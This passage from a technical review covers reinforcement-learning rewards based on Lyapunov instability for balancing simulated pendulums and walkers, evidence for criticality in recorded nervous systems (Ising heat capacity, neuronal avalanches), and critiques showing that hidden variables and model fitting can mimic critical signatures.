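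The theorem concerns an endless run in which all rewards count equally, but in training a reward 1,000 steps away counted 37% as much as an immediate one. This approximation seems harmless here, since a variant that maximised the average reward did just as well.

### Standing up, hopping and running

Shah and colleagues first checked the calculation on the Lorenz system, whose only positive Lyapunov exponent is 0.906 nats per second. A network that learned to predict future rewards converged to this value for discount factors from 0 to 0.9. An agent has nothing to control in the Lorenz system, so this check tests only the estimate.

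They then trained agents on the new reward alone. The test systems were a pole on a cart, a double pendulum, a triple pendulum, and a "gibbon", which is a flat humanoid figure that hangs by its feet. Each system started each test hanging. The table gives the average height of the tip or head over the last tenth of the run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright.

| System | CIP with planner | Empowerment | Forward CIP | Best of four other rewards |
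|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The first two columns of results come from Shah and Tiomkin, and the last two come from Shah and colleagues, who changed some of the bodies. The values are averages over 10 random seeds, except for empowerment, whose runs do not vary. The four other rewards encourage agents to visit varied states, learn distinguishable skills or seek outcomes they predict badly. None of these rewards gives agents much incentive to stay upright, so the agents' low heights are not surprising.

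Empowerment is the fairer comparison, but Shah and Tiomkin tested it without a planner. The agent took whichever action most increased empowerment, so part of the gap may come from the search method. Tiomkin and colleagues had earlier used empowerment to balance a double pendulum with the motor between the two links, but in the later test the motor was at the base. Shah and colleagues did not test empowerment or SuPLE. They object to SuPLE on theoretical grounds, arguing that it needs a chosen horizon, computes exponents along uncontrolled trajectories, and counts the same growth repeatedly in overlapping windows.

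In the last experiment, simulated hoppers and walkers trained on forward CIP and then also received a reward for forward speed. Their score comes from a hand-designed reward that was not used in training and that also requires an upright posture.

| Training reward | Hopper speed, torso height | Hopper score | Walker speed, torso height | Walker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward CIP and speed | 1.47 m/s, 0.73 m | 0.39 | 4.53 m/s, 1.19 m | 0.60 |
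| Speed only | 0.77 m/s, 0.33 m | 0.00 | 4.41 m/s, 0.46 m | 0.10 |
| Hand-designed | 1.04 m/s, 0.79 m | 0.52 | 6.07 m/s, 1.13 m | 0.78 |

When rewarded for speed alone, both bodies scooted along the ground. With forward CIP, the hopper hopped and the walker ran upright. The hopper's score varied widely because in some runs it crouched below the height at which the hand-designed reward drops to zero. Agents pre-trained on the four other rewards also scooted, but the comparison somewhat favours CIP because only the CIP agents kept receiving their original reward once the speed reward began.

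### Where the reward fails

Some of the most unstable motions are useless. Without extra joint damping, the pendulum agents could collect reward by spinning freely, and the hopper by thrashing about. Shah and colleagues added damping to remove these solutions, but this brings back some of the human design that the method is meant to avoid. They acknowledge that the objective still needs fixing. Returning to the difference between open and closed loop might not fix it, because in the linearised theory even a weak motor can correct a small enough disturbance, including one during a spin.

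Half of the gibbon's training episodes began near the upright position, so its result is weaker evidence than the pendulums' results that the reward leads an agent from the bottom to upright.

The calculation needs the Jacobian at every step. The simulator supplies it, but a real robot would need a learned model of its own dynamics. The memory S also grows with the square of the number of state variables. For the walker, whose state has 18 numbers, S adds another 171.

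The deeper limitation is that the reward can only lead to unstable states, so a designer cannot use it to pick an arbitrary goal, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. When Shah and Tiomkin put a ball in a box whose walls absorbed half its speed, the agent learned to avoid the walls, because collisions reduce the growth of disturbances. This behavior would be of little use for a task such as pressing a button on the wall.

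### What this implies for heat capacity

An agent that seeks an unstable body should still keep the controlled system stable, so a balancing controller should have a positive Lyapunov exponent in open loop and a negative one in closed loop. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured exponents with feedback included and found that trained walking and running agents were chaotic. When they penalised the spread of predicted trajectories during training, the largest exponent fell in six of seven tasks. Under sensor noise, agents trained this way did better in four of the six tasks tested and about as well in the other two.

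Instability is not always the best thing to reward, even in open loop. In *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, Andrejev (2026) trained an agent that could move a pendulum's pivot only up and down. The reward was the negative of the largest Lyapunov exponent, again with the actions treated as fixed. The pendulum started out falling at 10 degrees from vertical, and the agent learned to shake the pivot so that it came almost to rest about a quarter of a degree from vertical. Rewarding stability therefore also produced an upright pendulum, although this agent started near the top and did not have to find the upright position.

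None of these experiments measured a network's heat capacity. The feed-forward controllers found and held unstable states without any tuning of their internal activity, so such tasks do not require an internally critical network. Training Ising controllers on the same reward, with each held at a different δ, could show whether criticality helps.

The two boundaries might be connected in a controller that keeps adapting. *Instability and Information* (2015) argues that balancing a stick removes the motion that reveals how the stick behaves. With only noise left to learn from, the controller's estimates get worse, which can draw an adaptive controller toward a critical point. Shah and colleagues tested policies after training had ended, so their results are not evidence for or against this idea.

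CIP and heat capacity both replace a task with a measure of sensitivity, but success with one is weak evidence for the other. CIP works on these bodies because the posture people want happens to be the one in which small disturbances grow fastest. The three-unit controller showed that a network's heat-capacity peak has no such connection to useful behaviour.

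## Signs of criticality in recorded nervous systems

If evolution and learning keep real nervous systems near a critical point, engineers have a reason to build controllers that operate near one too. Neuroscientists have looked for evidence in two largely separate ways. Some fit an Ising model to recorded activity and compute the model's heat capacity, as Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did for their foraging agents. Others study how bursts of activity spread through neural tissue and die out. The two approaches concern different phase boundaries, so signs of criticality found with one do not confirm the other.

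### An Ising model of recorded neurons

Most neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. To analyze a recording, researchers divide time into short bins and give each neuron a state of +1 in a bin if it spiked at least once and −1 otherwise. The states of all the neurons in a bin form a pattern. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so no experiment is long enough to measure how often each one occurs.

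A maximum entropy model avoids this problem by matching only a few averages of the data and being as random as possible otherwise. If the averages are the firing rate of each neuron and the correlation between each pair, the most random distribution that matches them is the Boltzmann distribution of an Ising network at β = 1. A program fits the network's biases and couplings much as Aguilera and Bedia's correlation rule does, but the targets come from living neurons instead of a critical magnet.

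Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues fitted such a model to a salamander retina in *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009). Electrodes recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, while a 26-second film of natural scenes played 145 times. The recording yielded 189,950 bins of 20 milliseconds. The model has 820 parameters (40 biases and 780 couplings).

The researchers tested the model on features they had not used in the fit. All 40 cells were silent in 55.0% of the bins, and the model predicted 50.2%. It also predicted the correlations among groups of three cells, although it overestimated the largest ones by about 7%. Independent neurons would have no such correlations. A coupling in the model need not correspond to a physical connection, because two cells that respond to the same part of the film also tend to spike together, and the fit does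 not distinguish a shared response from a connection.

Researchers then vary the fitted model's temperature T by dividing all its biases and couplings by T, with T = 1 for the recorded network. The recorded network is on the ordered side of the heat capacity peak if the peak lies above T = 1, and on the disordered side if it lies below. The distance to criticality used for the foraging agents, δ, is minus the base-10 logarithm of the peak temperature.

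In groups of five cells from the salamander retina, the heat capacity peaked at T of about 1.7. With all 40 cells it peaked at about 1.3, which moved δ from −0.23 to −0.11. The heat capacity per neuron was also about 40% higher. Independent neurons with the same firing rates would peak at about 1.7 regardless of their number, so the shift comes from the correlations, though each is weak.

To predict the results of a larger recording, Tkačik and colleagues built three artificial networks of 120 neurons. They drew each neuron's firing rate and each pair's correlation at random from the measured values, then fitted an Ising model as before. The heat capacity peaked at T = 1.07 ± 0.02, a δ of about −0.03. For comparison, the foragers' typical δ of −0.41 corresponds to a peak at T = 2.6.

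This extrapolation assumes that correlations stay equally strong as the network grows, and the assumption almost guarantees the result. The paper itself explains why, using a simple network in which all units have equal couplings and no bias. If the average correlation is c, the strength of the couplings relative to the critical value is

Nc/(1 + Nc).

For c = 0.05 this ratio is 0.67 with 40 units, 0.86 with 120 and 0.98 with 1,000. Any fixed correlation, however weak, brings a large enough network of this kind close to its critical point. Assuming a fixed correlation is reasonable for about 200 cells, because correlations in the retina hardly change with distance within a patch of that size. But because of this assumption, the artificial networks could not replace a larger recording.

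Besides complete silence, the 40-cell model had four patterns whose energy could not be lowered by flipping any one cell. Across repeated showings of the film, the recorded activity fell into the basins of the same patterns at the same moments, although the exact spikes varied. The stimulus therefore helped determine which collective state appeared, and a controller would need its inputs to do the same.

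### One hundred and sixty cells

Five years later, Tkačik and colleagues analyzed recordings of 160 cells from a salamander retina during a film of fish swimming in a tank. They fitted models to groups of 20 to 120 cells, also matching the probability that any given number of cells would spike in the same bin. The peak in specific heat grew with group size and moved closer to T = 1, as expected from the artificial networks. Models of 100 cells had nearly the same peak when fitted to only a tenth of the data, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

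The researchers also analysed the recording without a fitted model, by counting patterns. They gave the most common pattern an energy of zero. The energy E of any other pattern was the logarithm of how many times rarer it was. The entropy S(E) was the logarithm of the number of patterns with an energy of E or less. They did this for 1,000 random groups of cells at each size and extrapolated to an infinitely large group, with the result

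S/N = (0.974 ± 0.021) E/N − (0.005 ± 0.003).

Entropy was therefore almost equal to energy. If the slope is exactly 1, patterns that are ten times rarer are also ten times more numerous. This is equivalent to Zipf's law, which the patterns of Aguilera and Bedia's trained controllers also followed approximately. At an ordinary critical point, the balance between rarity and number holds only near the typical energy. In the retinal models of 120 cells, it held over a factor of about 10¹⁰ in probability, and Tkačik and colleagues describe this as a very unusual kind of critical point.

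The extrapolation depends heavily on the common patterns. With all 160 cells, most patterns appeared only once, and only about 1,000 appeared often enough to estimate their probabilities reasonably well. In large groups, direct counting therefore covers only the low-energy end of the line. The fitted models cover the rest and agree with the counts where the two overlap.

Changing T alters firing rates as well as correlations, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a factor α that strengthened or weakened the correlations while keeping every cell's firing rate at its measured value. The cells were independent at α = 0, while at α = 2 some pairs were very strongly correlated and the activity clustered around a few typical patterns. Specific heat peaked near α = 1, the measured correlation strength, and the peak was higher and closer to α = 1 in larger groups of cells. The plot of entropy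 against energy was also straightest at α = 1. The firing rates alone are therefore unlikely to produce the peak, but the analysis does not explain why the correlations have the strength they do.

Tkačik and colleagues suggest that the retina tunes itself to the critical state by adapting to what it sees. They found similar peaks in heat capacity with flickering checkerboards and with uniform flicker, but whether such peaks need any tuning is disputed. If the retina does tune itself this way, a sudden change in the statistics of the scene should move it away from the critical state, and adaptation should then bring it back. Observing this would be better evidence for tuning than a peak in a retina that has already adapted.

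### Patterns that extend over time

The heat capacities described so far do not depend on the order in which patterns occur. *Dynamical criticality in the collective activity of a population of retinal neurons* (Mora, Deny and Marre, 2018) takes order into account by treating a whole stretch of spiking as one pattern. For N neurons and L time bins, such a pattern consists of N × L states, one for each neuron in each bin, and the specific heat is the heat capacity divided by this number.

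One study recorded 185 cells from a rat retina for an hour while dark bars moved randomly across a screen. Modeling every cell at every moment would have required far too many parameters, so the model describes only how many cells spike in each 10-millisecond bin and how this number relates to the numbers up to four bins later. Although it directly covers only 50 milliseconds, it predicted the sizes and durations of bursts lasting seconds.

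Without the links across time, the specific heat had only a moderate peak, far from T = 1. Including them made the peak about ten times higher and moved it much closer to T = 1. This peak was also higher and sharper in larger groups of cells. Mora and colleagues suggest that the weak peak without the links may differ from the salamander results because of the species, since ganglion cells fire much faster in the rat.

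This version of the specific heat also has a direct connection to spreading activity. Suppose the number of active cells K follows

K(t+1) = aK(t) + b + noise.

For a given mean and variance of K, the specific heat at T = 1 is then proportional to (1 + a)/(1 − a). This factor is 1 when a = 0, 19 when a = 0.9 and 99 when a = 0.98. Mora and colleagues also simulated a branching network, in which each spike can trigger others. Its specific heat diverged at a branching ratio of 1. A heat capacity that includes time can therefore be used to find the boundary of self-sustaining activity, which the ordinary version may not show. A designer could apply the same measure to a controller.

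But a large value doesn't show why activity persists. The number of active cells may change slowly because the cells excite one another or because the bars take many bins to cross the screen. A model of only the total number of spikes can't distinguish these two causes.

### A worm and a sleeping cortex

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and they do not produce conventional spikes. In *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain*, Chen, Randi and colleagues (2018) measured calcium levels, which follow electrical activity, in immobilised worms. They classified each neuron's signal as rising, falling or flat, and fitted a three-state version of the Ising model.

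As the groups grew from 10 to 50 neurons, the heat-capacity peak moved toward T = 1 from below. The recorded network was therefore on the disordered side of its peak, whereas the salamander retina was on the ordered side. Both networks get closer to the peak as the number of neurons grows, but δ has opposite signs in the two, so engineers have no consistent sign to copy. The worms could not move during the experiment, so it does not show where the network operates when it controls a body.

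*Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex* (Zanoci, Dehghani and Tegmark, 2018) used overnight recordings from the temporal cortex of two patients. One recording included 92 neurons, but most fired too rarely to give reliable parameters. The researchers fitted the model ten times from different starting values and kept only neurons whose parameters were reasonably similar across fits, which left about 20 in each sleep state. The heat capacity peaked slightly above T = 1 when the patients were awake, in light sleep and in deep sleep. This was true for excitatory neurons (which make other neurons more likely to spike), inhibitory neurons (which make them less likely to spike), and both together.

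The heat capacity peak stayed in nearly the same position in waking and sleep, even though the firing rates and correlations of individual neurons changed a great deal. This is a problem for the idea that the peak marks a state of high performance. A person responds to the world far better when awake than in deep sleep, yet the heat capacity hardly differed between the two. Either the cortex is equally close to a critical point in both states, and closeness is not enough for good responses, or the peak measures something else.

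Zanoci and colleagues lean toward caution. They note that an Ising model can produce long-range correlations only near its critical point, so a model fitted to any data with such correlations will probably end up near that point. The groups of neurons were also small, some with as few as six excitatory cells. Earlier analyses of the same recordings had found no power-law scaling, the usual sign of criticality in research on spreading activity.

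### Neuronal avalanches

A neuronal avalanche is a run of consecutive active time bins with a silent bin before and after it. Its size is the number of events and its duration is the number of bins. For example, six bins with 0, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 0 events contain one avalanche of size 4 and duration 2, and another of size 2 and duration 1. With bins twice as wide, the counts become 1, 3 and 2, which form a single avalanche of size 6. If an event is a large voltage change at an electrode, the result also depends on the threshold. *Multiscale intracranial EEG dynamics across sleep–wake states*, for instance, counts an electrode as active when its signal drops more than two standard deviations below its mean.

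In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed arrays of electrodes on slices and cultures of rat cortex. The probability of an avalanche of size S fell off roughly as S^(−3/2), so a 40-electrode avalanche was about an eighth as likely as a 10-electrode one. A critical branching process has the same exponent. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) recount in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that activity at one place also led on average to activity at one other, which is a branching ratio of 1. The power law extended up to the size of the array with 15, 30 or 60 electrodes, whereas a natural limit on avalanche size would have appeared at the same point in all three.

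Researchers have since reported similar avalanches in zebrafish, turtles, rodents, monkeys and humans (Morrell et al., 2023). In 2005, Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used drugs to strengthen either excitation or inhibition in cortical tissue. Both treatments moved the avalanche sizes away from a power law, as expected if the untreated tissue lay between a subcritical and a supercritical state.

The exponent is less informative than it first seemed. Sipling and colleagues cite many later experiments and simulations with exponents other than 3/2, and the value often changes with the bin width and event threshold. An analysis may therefore agree with the branching prediction partly because of these choices.

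### Slightly below the critical point

Spikes from living animals did not show the same pattern as voltages in slices. In 2014, Viola Priesemann and colleagues compared two standard critical models with spikes from awake rats, awake monkeys and anaesthetised cats. Neither model matched the recordings until the researchers sampled only some of its units, gave it more outside input, and made it slightly subcritical. With more input, new avalanches began before earlier ones had ended, so a recording of real cortex probably contains overlapping avalanches.

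Recording only some of the neurons can lead a researcher to greatly underestimate the branching ratio m. If the researcher records every spike and the outside input is steady, a regression of activity k steps later on present activity has a slope of m^k. A recording of a small sample misses most of the spikes that each spike triggers, so the slope is much smaller. For example, a network with m = 0.98 might show a slope of 0.098 after one step. A researcher who took this slope for m would conclude that activity dies out almost at once.

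Jens Wilting and Priesemann solved this problem in 2018 by measuring the slope at many delays. Incomplete sampling multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it does not affect how fast the slopes decline. In the example, the slope is 0.098 after one step and 0.096 after two, and dividing the second by the first gives the true value of 0.98. In the cortex of rats, cats and monkeys, they found a typical m of about 0.98 for steps of four milliseconds. At that value, each spike from outside leads to 50 spikes in total, including itself, and the effect of an input fades over about 200 milliseconds.

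A network with m = 0.98 has much of the amplification and memory that make criticality attractive, with some margin before activity sustains itself. Priesemann and colleagues suggest that this margin protects against the runaway activity of epilepsy. The estimate of m still assumes steady input. If input to the cortex rises and falls slowly, activity will persist partly because of the input, and the calculated m will be too close to 1. Switching between a quiet and an active state can have the same effect, as it did on the neuromorphic chip with 512 neurons.

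The salamander retina is also slightly subcritical, but in the Ising sense, meaning that it is too ordered to be critical. A designer therefore cannot treat the two results as measuring the same distance from criticality.

### Can power laws prove criticality?

In 2017, Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe challenged the use of power-law avalanches as evidence of criticality. They found such avalanches in model networks that fired irregularly and were far from any critical point. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random units that had similar statistics, so the avalanches did not require neurons to trigger one another.

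Many researchers responded by asking for more than a power law. The usual stricter test uses three exponents. If the probability of an avalanche falls as S^(−x) with its size and as D^(−y) with its duration, and the average size grows as D^z, then at a critical point

(y − 1)/(x − 1) = z.

In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen said that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise" and called this exponent relation the only true signature of criticality so far. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* also treats how closely data fit such relations as a fairly reliable indicator of the distance to criticality.

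However, if size depends closely on duration, the relation follows from simple algebra, without assuming a phase transition. Suppose every avalanche of duration D has size D^z. The avalanches that last longer than D are then exactly those larger than D^z. Their share of all avalanches falls as D^(1−y) when calculated from the distribution of durations, and as D^(z(1−x)) when calculated from the distribution of sizes, so y − 1 must equal z(x − 1).

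In a coin-tossing game, for example, a player wins or loses one unit on each fair toss. An "avalanche" lasts from when the total leaves zero until it returns, and its size is the sum of the total's distances from zero after each toss in that period.

| Process | Size exponent x | Duration exponent y | Growth exponent z | (y − 1)/(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching | 3/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
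| Fair coin tosses | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Both processes satisfy the relation. The coin game has no interacting units, so it has no collective critical point. A fair coin is still a boundary case, because an unfair one would make very long avalanches much rarer.

Data collapse is a version of the same test that uses more of the data than three fitted exponents do. For each duration D, the researcher averages the activity at each moment across all avalanches of that duration, then divides time by D and the height of the curve by D^(z−1). If the avalanches have no characteristic scale, the rescaled curves for long and short avalanches have the same shape. Such a collapse does not establish that the network is at a critical point, because Touboul and Destexhe also found one in their non-critical networks.

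According to Sipling and colleagues, Beggs answered these objections in 2022 by arguing that the counterexamples lack features that real neural systems must have. In his account, signs of criticality in a brain should come from collective behaviour, involve correlations over long times and support information processing. Independent random units do not behave collectively, so his reply works against the simplest counterexamples. It does not rule out a collective mechanism that produces the same signs away from a critical point.

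### Slow resources as an alternative

Sipling and colleagues propose a mechanism that can create correlations over long distances. Neurons need energy and chemical supplies to spike, and these take much longer to recover than a spike lasts, so the remaining supply acts as a record of recent activity. In simulations and analytical work, the researchers found that coupling a fast variable to a slow one in this way can produce such correlations.

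Sipling and colleagues' main example is a model of neural activity on a square grid. They varied the timescale of the resources relative to that of the activity. At relative timescales below about 25 the grid was almost silent, and above about 82 it was constantly active. Throughout the range in between, avalanche sizes followed power laws. Sipling and colleagues interpret this range as a separate phase, in which power laws appear without tuning. They argue that near an ordinary critical point, the power law should disappear after a small change in the parameters.

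The width of the range suggests a real phase but doesn't prove it, because on a small grid even an ordinary critical point has a band around it in which correlations extend from edge to edge. If the range is a real phase, it should stay about as wide on much larger grids. The researchers also propose a test on cultured neurons, in which a drug that slows energy production could gradually lengthen the resource timescale. The resource explanation gains support if the power laws survive a large change in that timescale, while a critical point becomes more likely if they soon vanish.

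The two explanations also account differently for one of the best experiments on regulation. Hengen's group recorded the visual cortex of rats for days and closed one eye of each animal. The avalanche statistics moved away from criticality, then recovered over the next day or two. This was more than 30 hours before the firing rates recovered, so it was not a by-product of normal firing rates. The group concluded that the cortex regulates its distance from criticality. Sipling and colleagues reply that slow resources also need time to build up again after a disturbance, so a delayed recovery does not require a critical point that attracts the network.

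### The 2025 review and its critics

Hengen and Woodrow Shew make the strongest recent case for criticality in their 2025 *Neuron* review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* They argue that development, learning and daily regulation all bring the brain toward the same critical state. In The Transmitter's (2025) summary of their view, criticality is a homeostatic set point that the brain actively returns to, much as the body returns to its normal temperature.

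A meta-analysis of 143 datasets from work published between 2003 and 2024 concluded that a long-standing disagreement among these studies came from a simple choice of method, not from the underlying brain dynamics. If so, negative results are weaker evidence against criticality than they seemed.

Sipling and colleagues cite the review but do not re-examine its meta-analysis. They object to inferring a critical point from scale-free activity. Many datasets with consistent exponents would show that brain activity often lacks a characteristic scale, but slow resources could explain that as well as criticality could. An experiment that changes the resource timescale could settle this part of the dispute, while more datasets of the same kind could not.

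In their November 2026 editorial, Erdi and Ribeiro still list what would count as definitive evidence as an open question. They also describe a test by Li and colleagues in which changing the time bins and signal processing heavily distorted the scaling exponents, even though the network's dynamics stayed fixed. This makes it plausible that differences in method caused much of the earlier disagreement, as Hengen and Shew argue. But the choice of method could also make studies appear to agree.

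### From criticality to performance

In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that "criticality is the optimal computational state of the brain". This is the claim that matters to a designer, but it goes beyond what recordings can show, which is that a nervous system has the statistics of a near-critical network. To show that criticality improves performance, an experimenter would have to change only the system's distance from criticality, then measure performance.

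The heat-capacity studies did not test whether criticality improves performance, because the retinas were outside the animal, the worms could not move, and the temperature changed only in the models. Drug experiments do change the tissue, but a drug that blocks inhibition also raises firing rates and makes neurons fire together, so any of these changes could explain a drop in performance. Comparing natural states is similarly inconclusive, because an alert animal differs from a drowsy one in many ways besides its avalanches. Sipling and colleagues note that studies of information processing generally report scale-free avalanches and high performance together, without showing that a critical point is necessary.

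Wilting and Priesemann have suggested that a brain network only has to be good enough at each task and need not maximise sensitivity, memory and information transfer all at once. Sipling and colleagues add that saving energy may matter more once performance is sufficient. A nervous system could therefore operate near a critical point, or some distance from it, for reasons that would not apply to a simulated controller that does not need to save energy.

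The missing experiment is much easier in an artificial network. In the neuromorphic chip with 32 neurons, firing rates stayed roughly constant as the researchers moved the chip closer to the critical point. In an animal, researchers would have to adjust the interactions among many neurons while keeping their firing rates the same, and test the animal on both easy and hard tasks.

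## Heat-capacity peaks without a tuned critical point

Tkačik and colleagues took the growing specific-heat peak near T = 1 in the salamander retina as a sign that the retina tunes itself to a critical state. In *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*, Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2017) applied the same analysis to a simulated retina whose 316 cells have no connections to one another, and found the same growing peak.

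Each simulated cell's input is the light in a small patch of the image, minus some of the surrounding light, plus random noise. The cell spikes in a 20-millisecond bin if this total exceeds a threshold. Nearby cells look at overlapping patches and share part of their noise, so they tend to spike together although they don't affect each other. The researchers chose the settings to roughly match the firing rates and correlations of real salamander cells, but did not aim for a realistic retina.

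They drew ten random groups of cells at each of six sizes, from 20 to 120, and fitted the kind of model Tkačik and colleagues had used. The specific heat grew in proportion to group size, and its peak moved toward T = 1. The simulation also reproduced the effect of the stimulus. The recorded values in the table are for groups of 100 cells.

| Stimulus | Average correlation, simulated | Peak specific heat, simulated | Peak specific heat, recorded |
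|---|---|---|---|
| Random checkerboard | 0.033 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Natural scenes | 0.075 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Flicker of the whole screen | 0.341 | 3.09 | 2.4 |

The simulated peaks are about 30% to 60% too high, but they rank in the same order, and peaks are higher where correlations are stronger. A flickering screen drives all the cells up and down together, while a checkerboard gives distant cells unrelated input.

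In the simulation, cooling the model past such a peak mostly silences it. In one group of 100 cells, the share of patterns with at most one spike rose from 54% at T = 1 to 96% at T = 0.8. Correlations in the model also fall as it cools, whereas cooling a magnet makes its units more correlated.

### Why random groups produce a growing peak

The growth follows from how the number of spikes varies. Suppose every cell spikes in a bin with probability μ, and every pair of cells has correlation ρ. The number of spikes K among n cells then has the variance

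Var(K) = nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent cells, ρ is zero and the variance is proportional to n. For any fixed positive ρ, the variance eventually grows as n². Each extra spike makes a pattern rarer by a factor of about (1 − μ)/μ, so it adds the logarithm of that factor to the energy. Multiplying the variance of K by the square of this logarithm gives the heat capacity, and dividing by n gives the specific heat. For weak correlations and large n, each additional cell therefore raises the specific heat by about

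ρμ(1 − μ)[ln((1 − μ)/μ)]².

In the simulation with natural images, ρ was about 0.073 and μ about 0.03. The formula gives 0.026 per cell, or 2.6 for 100 cells. This is too high, partly because a correlation of 0.073 is not weak for cells that spike so rarely. Nonnenmacher and colleagues' exact formula for large groups gives about 0.016 per cell. Both formulas treat all cells as identical, so they explain the linear growth better than the height of the peak.

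In the retinal studies, ρ stays the same as the group grows because they picked cells at random from a single recording instead of comparing retinas of different sizes. A random group of any size has the same average correlation as the whole recording. In most physical systems, ρ would fall as the system grew, because a larger system contains more distant pairs and distant units are nearly independent.

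For example, 1,000 cells could be divided into 100 blocks of ten. Cells in the same block have a correlation of 0.5, and cells in different blocks are independent, so no collective behaviour extends beyond ten cells. The table gives the variance of the spike count divided by its value for independent cells.

| Cells analysed | Chosen at random | Whole blocks added in order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 5.5 |
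| 100 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The variance per cell keeps rising with random groups until the whole recording is in use, but it does not rise if a researcher adds one block after another.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues made this comparison in their simulated retina. When they added neighbouring cells in order, the growth of the specific heat slowed for natural images and checkerboards, and it stopped in much larger simulations. With whole-screen flicker, the growth stayed linear either way, because even the most distant cells received the same flicker.

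Using ordered groups might not change the result for the salamander recording, because correlations there hardly fall with distance across the small patch of retina that the electrodes covered. The two ways of choosing cells would give clearly different curves only if the patch were much wider than the range of the correlations.

### Hidden causes and the position of the peak

Correlated input can also explain why the peak moves to T = 1. *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) considers n units that do not interact but all respond to the same changing influence, such as the brightness of a scene. This influence is a hidden variable to an observer who sees only the units.

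If the hidden variable makes the active fraction r of the units vary widely, the probability stays spread over many values of r as the number of units n grows. There are roughly exp(nH(r)) patterns with a given r, where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), so each pattern must have a probability of roughly exp(−nH(r)), the inverse of that number. A pattern's energy, which is its negative log probability, therefore roughly equals the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of patterns with the same r. Tkačik and colleagues found this straight-line relation between entropy and energy in the retina.

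The balance holds only at T = 1. At any other temperature, the total weight of the patterns with active fraction r changes by a factor of

exp[nH(r)(1 − 1/T)].

At T = 1.1, this factor favours r = 0.1 over r = 0.01 by about 12 to 1 with 100 units, and by about 40 billion to 1 with 1,000. In a large population away from T = 1, a single typical value of r therefore dominates, and the specific heat stays finite. At T = 1 all the values of r still contribute, and the specific heat grows without limit as the population gets larger.

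Nonnenmacher and colleagues prove a version of this for models in which all neurons are statistically identical. The peak must move to T = 1, however weak or strong the correlations, except in a population of independent neurons and in the model with only equal pairwise couplings. In the second exception, large populations switch between active fractions r and 1 − r. Both fractions have the same number of patterns, so the switching adds little to the variance of the energy.

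The hidden variable has to vary enough. In an example by Schwab and colleagues with 100 units, entropy and energy matched when the shared input had a standard deviation of 1 or 100, but not when it was 0.1. The units do not have to be independent, since the result also appeared in a network of 200 units with random couplings and biases when the whole network's inverse temperature fluctuated.

*Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) gives a simpler account, which splits the variance of the energy into two parts. One is the average variance when the hidden variable is fixed, and the other is the variance of the mean energy as the hidden variable changes.

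For example, suppose 100 independent neurons each spike with a probability of 1% per bin in dim light and 10% in bright light, and the light is bright half of the time. Their specific heat at a fixed light level is about 0.3, averaged over the two levels. The mean energy differs by about 27 between the levels, which adds 1.8, for a total of 2.1. With 200 neurons, the average at a fixed light level is still 0.3, but the contribution from changing light doubles, which brings the total to 3.9.

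The share of the variance that comes from the hidden variable measures how much a known input contributes. For the 100 neurons, it was about 85%. A high share supports the hidden-variable explanation for a particular dataset. Zebrafish antibody sequences follow Zipf's law, but sequence length explained less than half of the variance in 12 of 14 datasets, which counts against length as the explanation. The law also held at each length separately, so some other mechanism must produce it.

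To apply the idea to neurons, Aitchison and colleagues flashed a light at 30 ganglion cells from three mouse retinas. They measured each cell's probability of spiking at each moment after the flash, then generated a million patterns in which the cells were independent apart from this shared timing. The patterns from all moments together followed Zipf's law, while those from any single tenth of a second followed it less well or not at all. Cells in different retinas cannot interact, so connections between cells were not necessary for Zipf's law. But the test used generated patterns rather than recorded ones, so it shows what shared timing can produce, not whether other factors also contribute in real cells.

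Not every shared input has this effect. Aitchison and colleagues describe a ring of neurons that each prefer a different direction. When the direction changes, different neurons become active, but overall activity and entropy stay almost the same. The changes in energy cancel, so Zipf's law does not appear.

Hidden variables can also reproduce the avalanche statistics that researchers treat as signs of criticality. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023) simulates 1,024 unconnected neurons that respond to five slowly changing inputs. The exponents were 1.89 for avalanche size and 2.11 for duration, which predict that size grows with duration to the power 1.24. The measured exponent was also 1.24, so the model passes the three-exponent test, which is stricter than testing for a power law alone. A single input worked only if it changed more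 slowly, over roughly 10,000 time steps or longer. The model in an earlier paper from the same group, *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (2020), needed at least five inputs to reproduce the scaling that appears when researchers repeatedly merge similar neurons.

### Why fitted models end up near critical points

Another objection concerns the fitting itself. Near a critical point, a tiny change in the couplings changes the correlations a lot, so fitting very different sets of data gives almost the same couplings.

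In *On the criticality of inferred models*, Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011) count the models that can be distinguished using a dataset of a given length. Most of these models lie in a small region around the critical point, where the Fisher information is highest. A fitted model can therefore have parameters very close to the critical values even when many distinguishable models lie in between.

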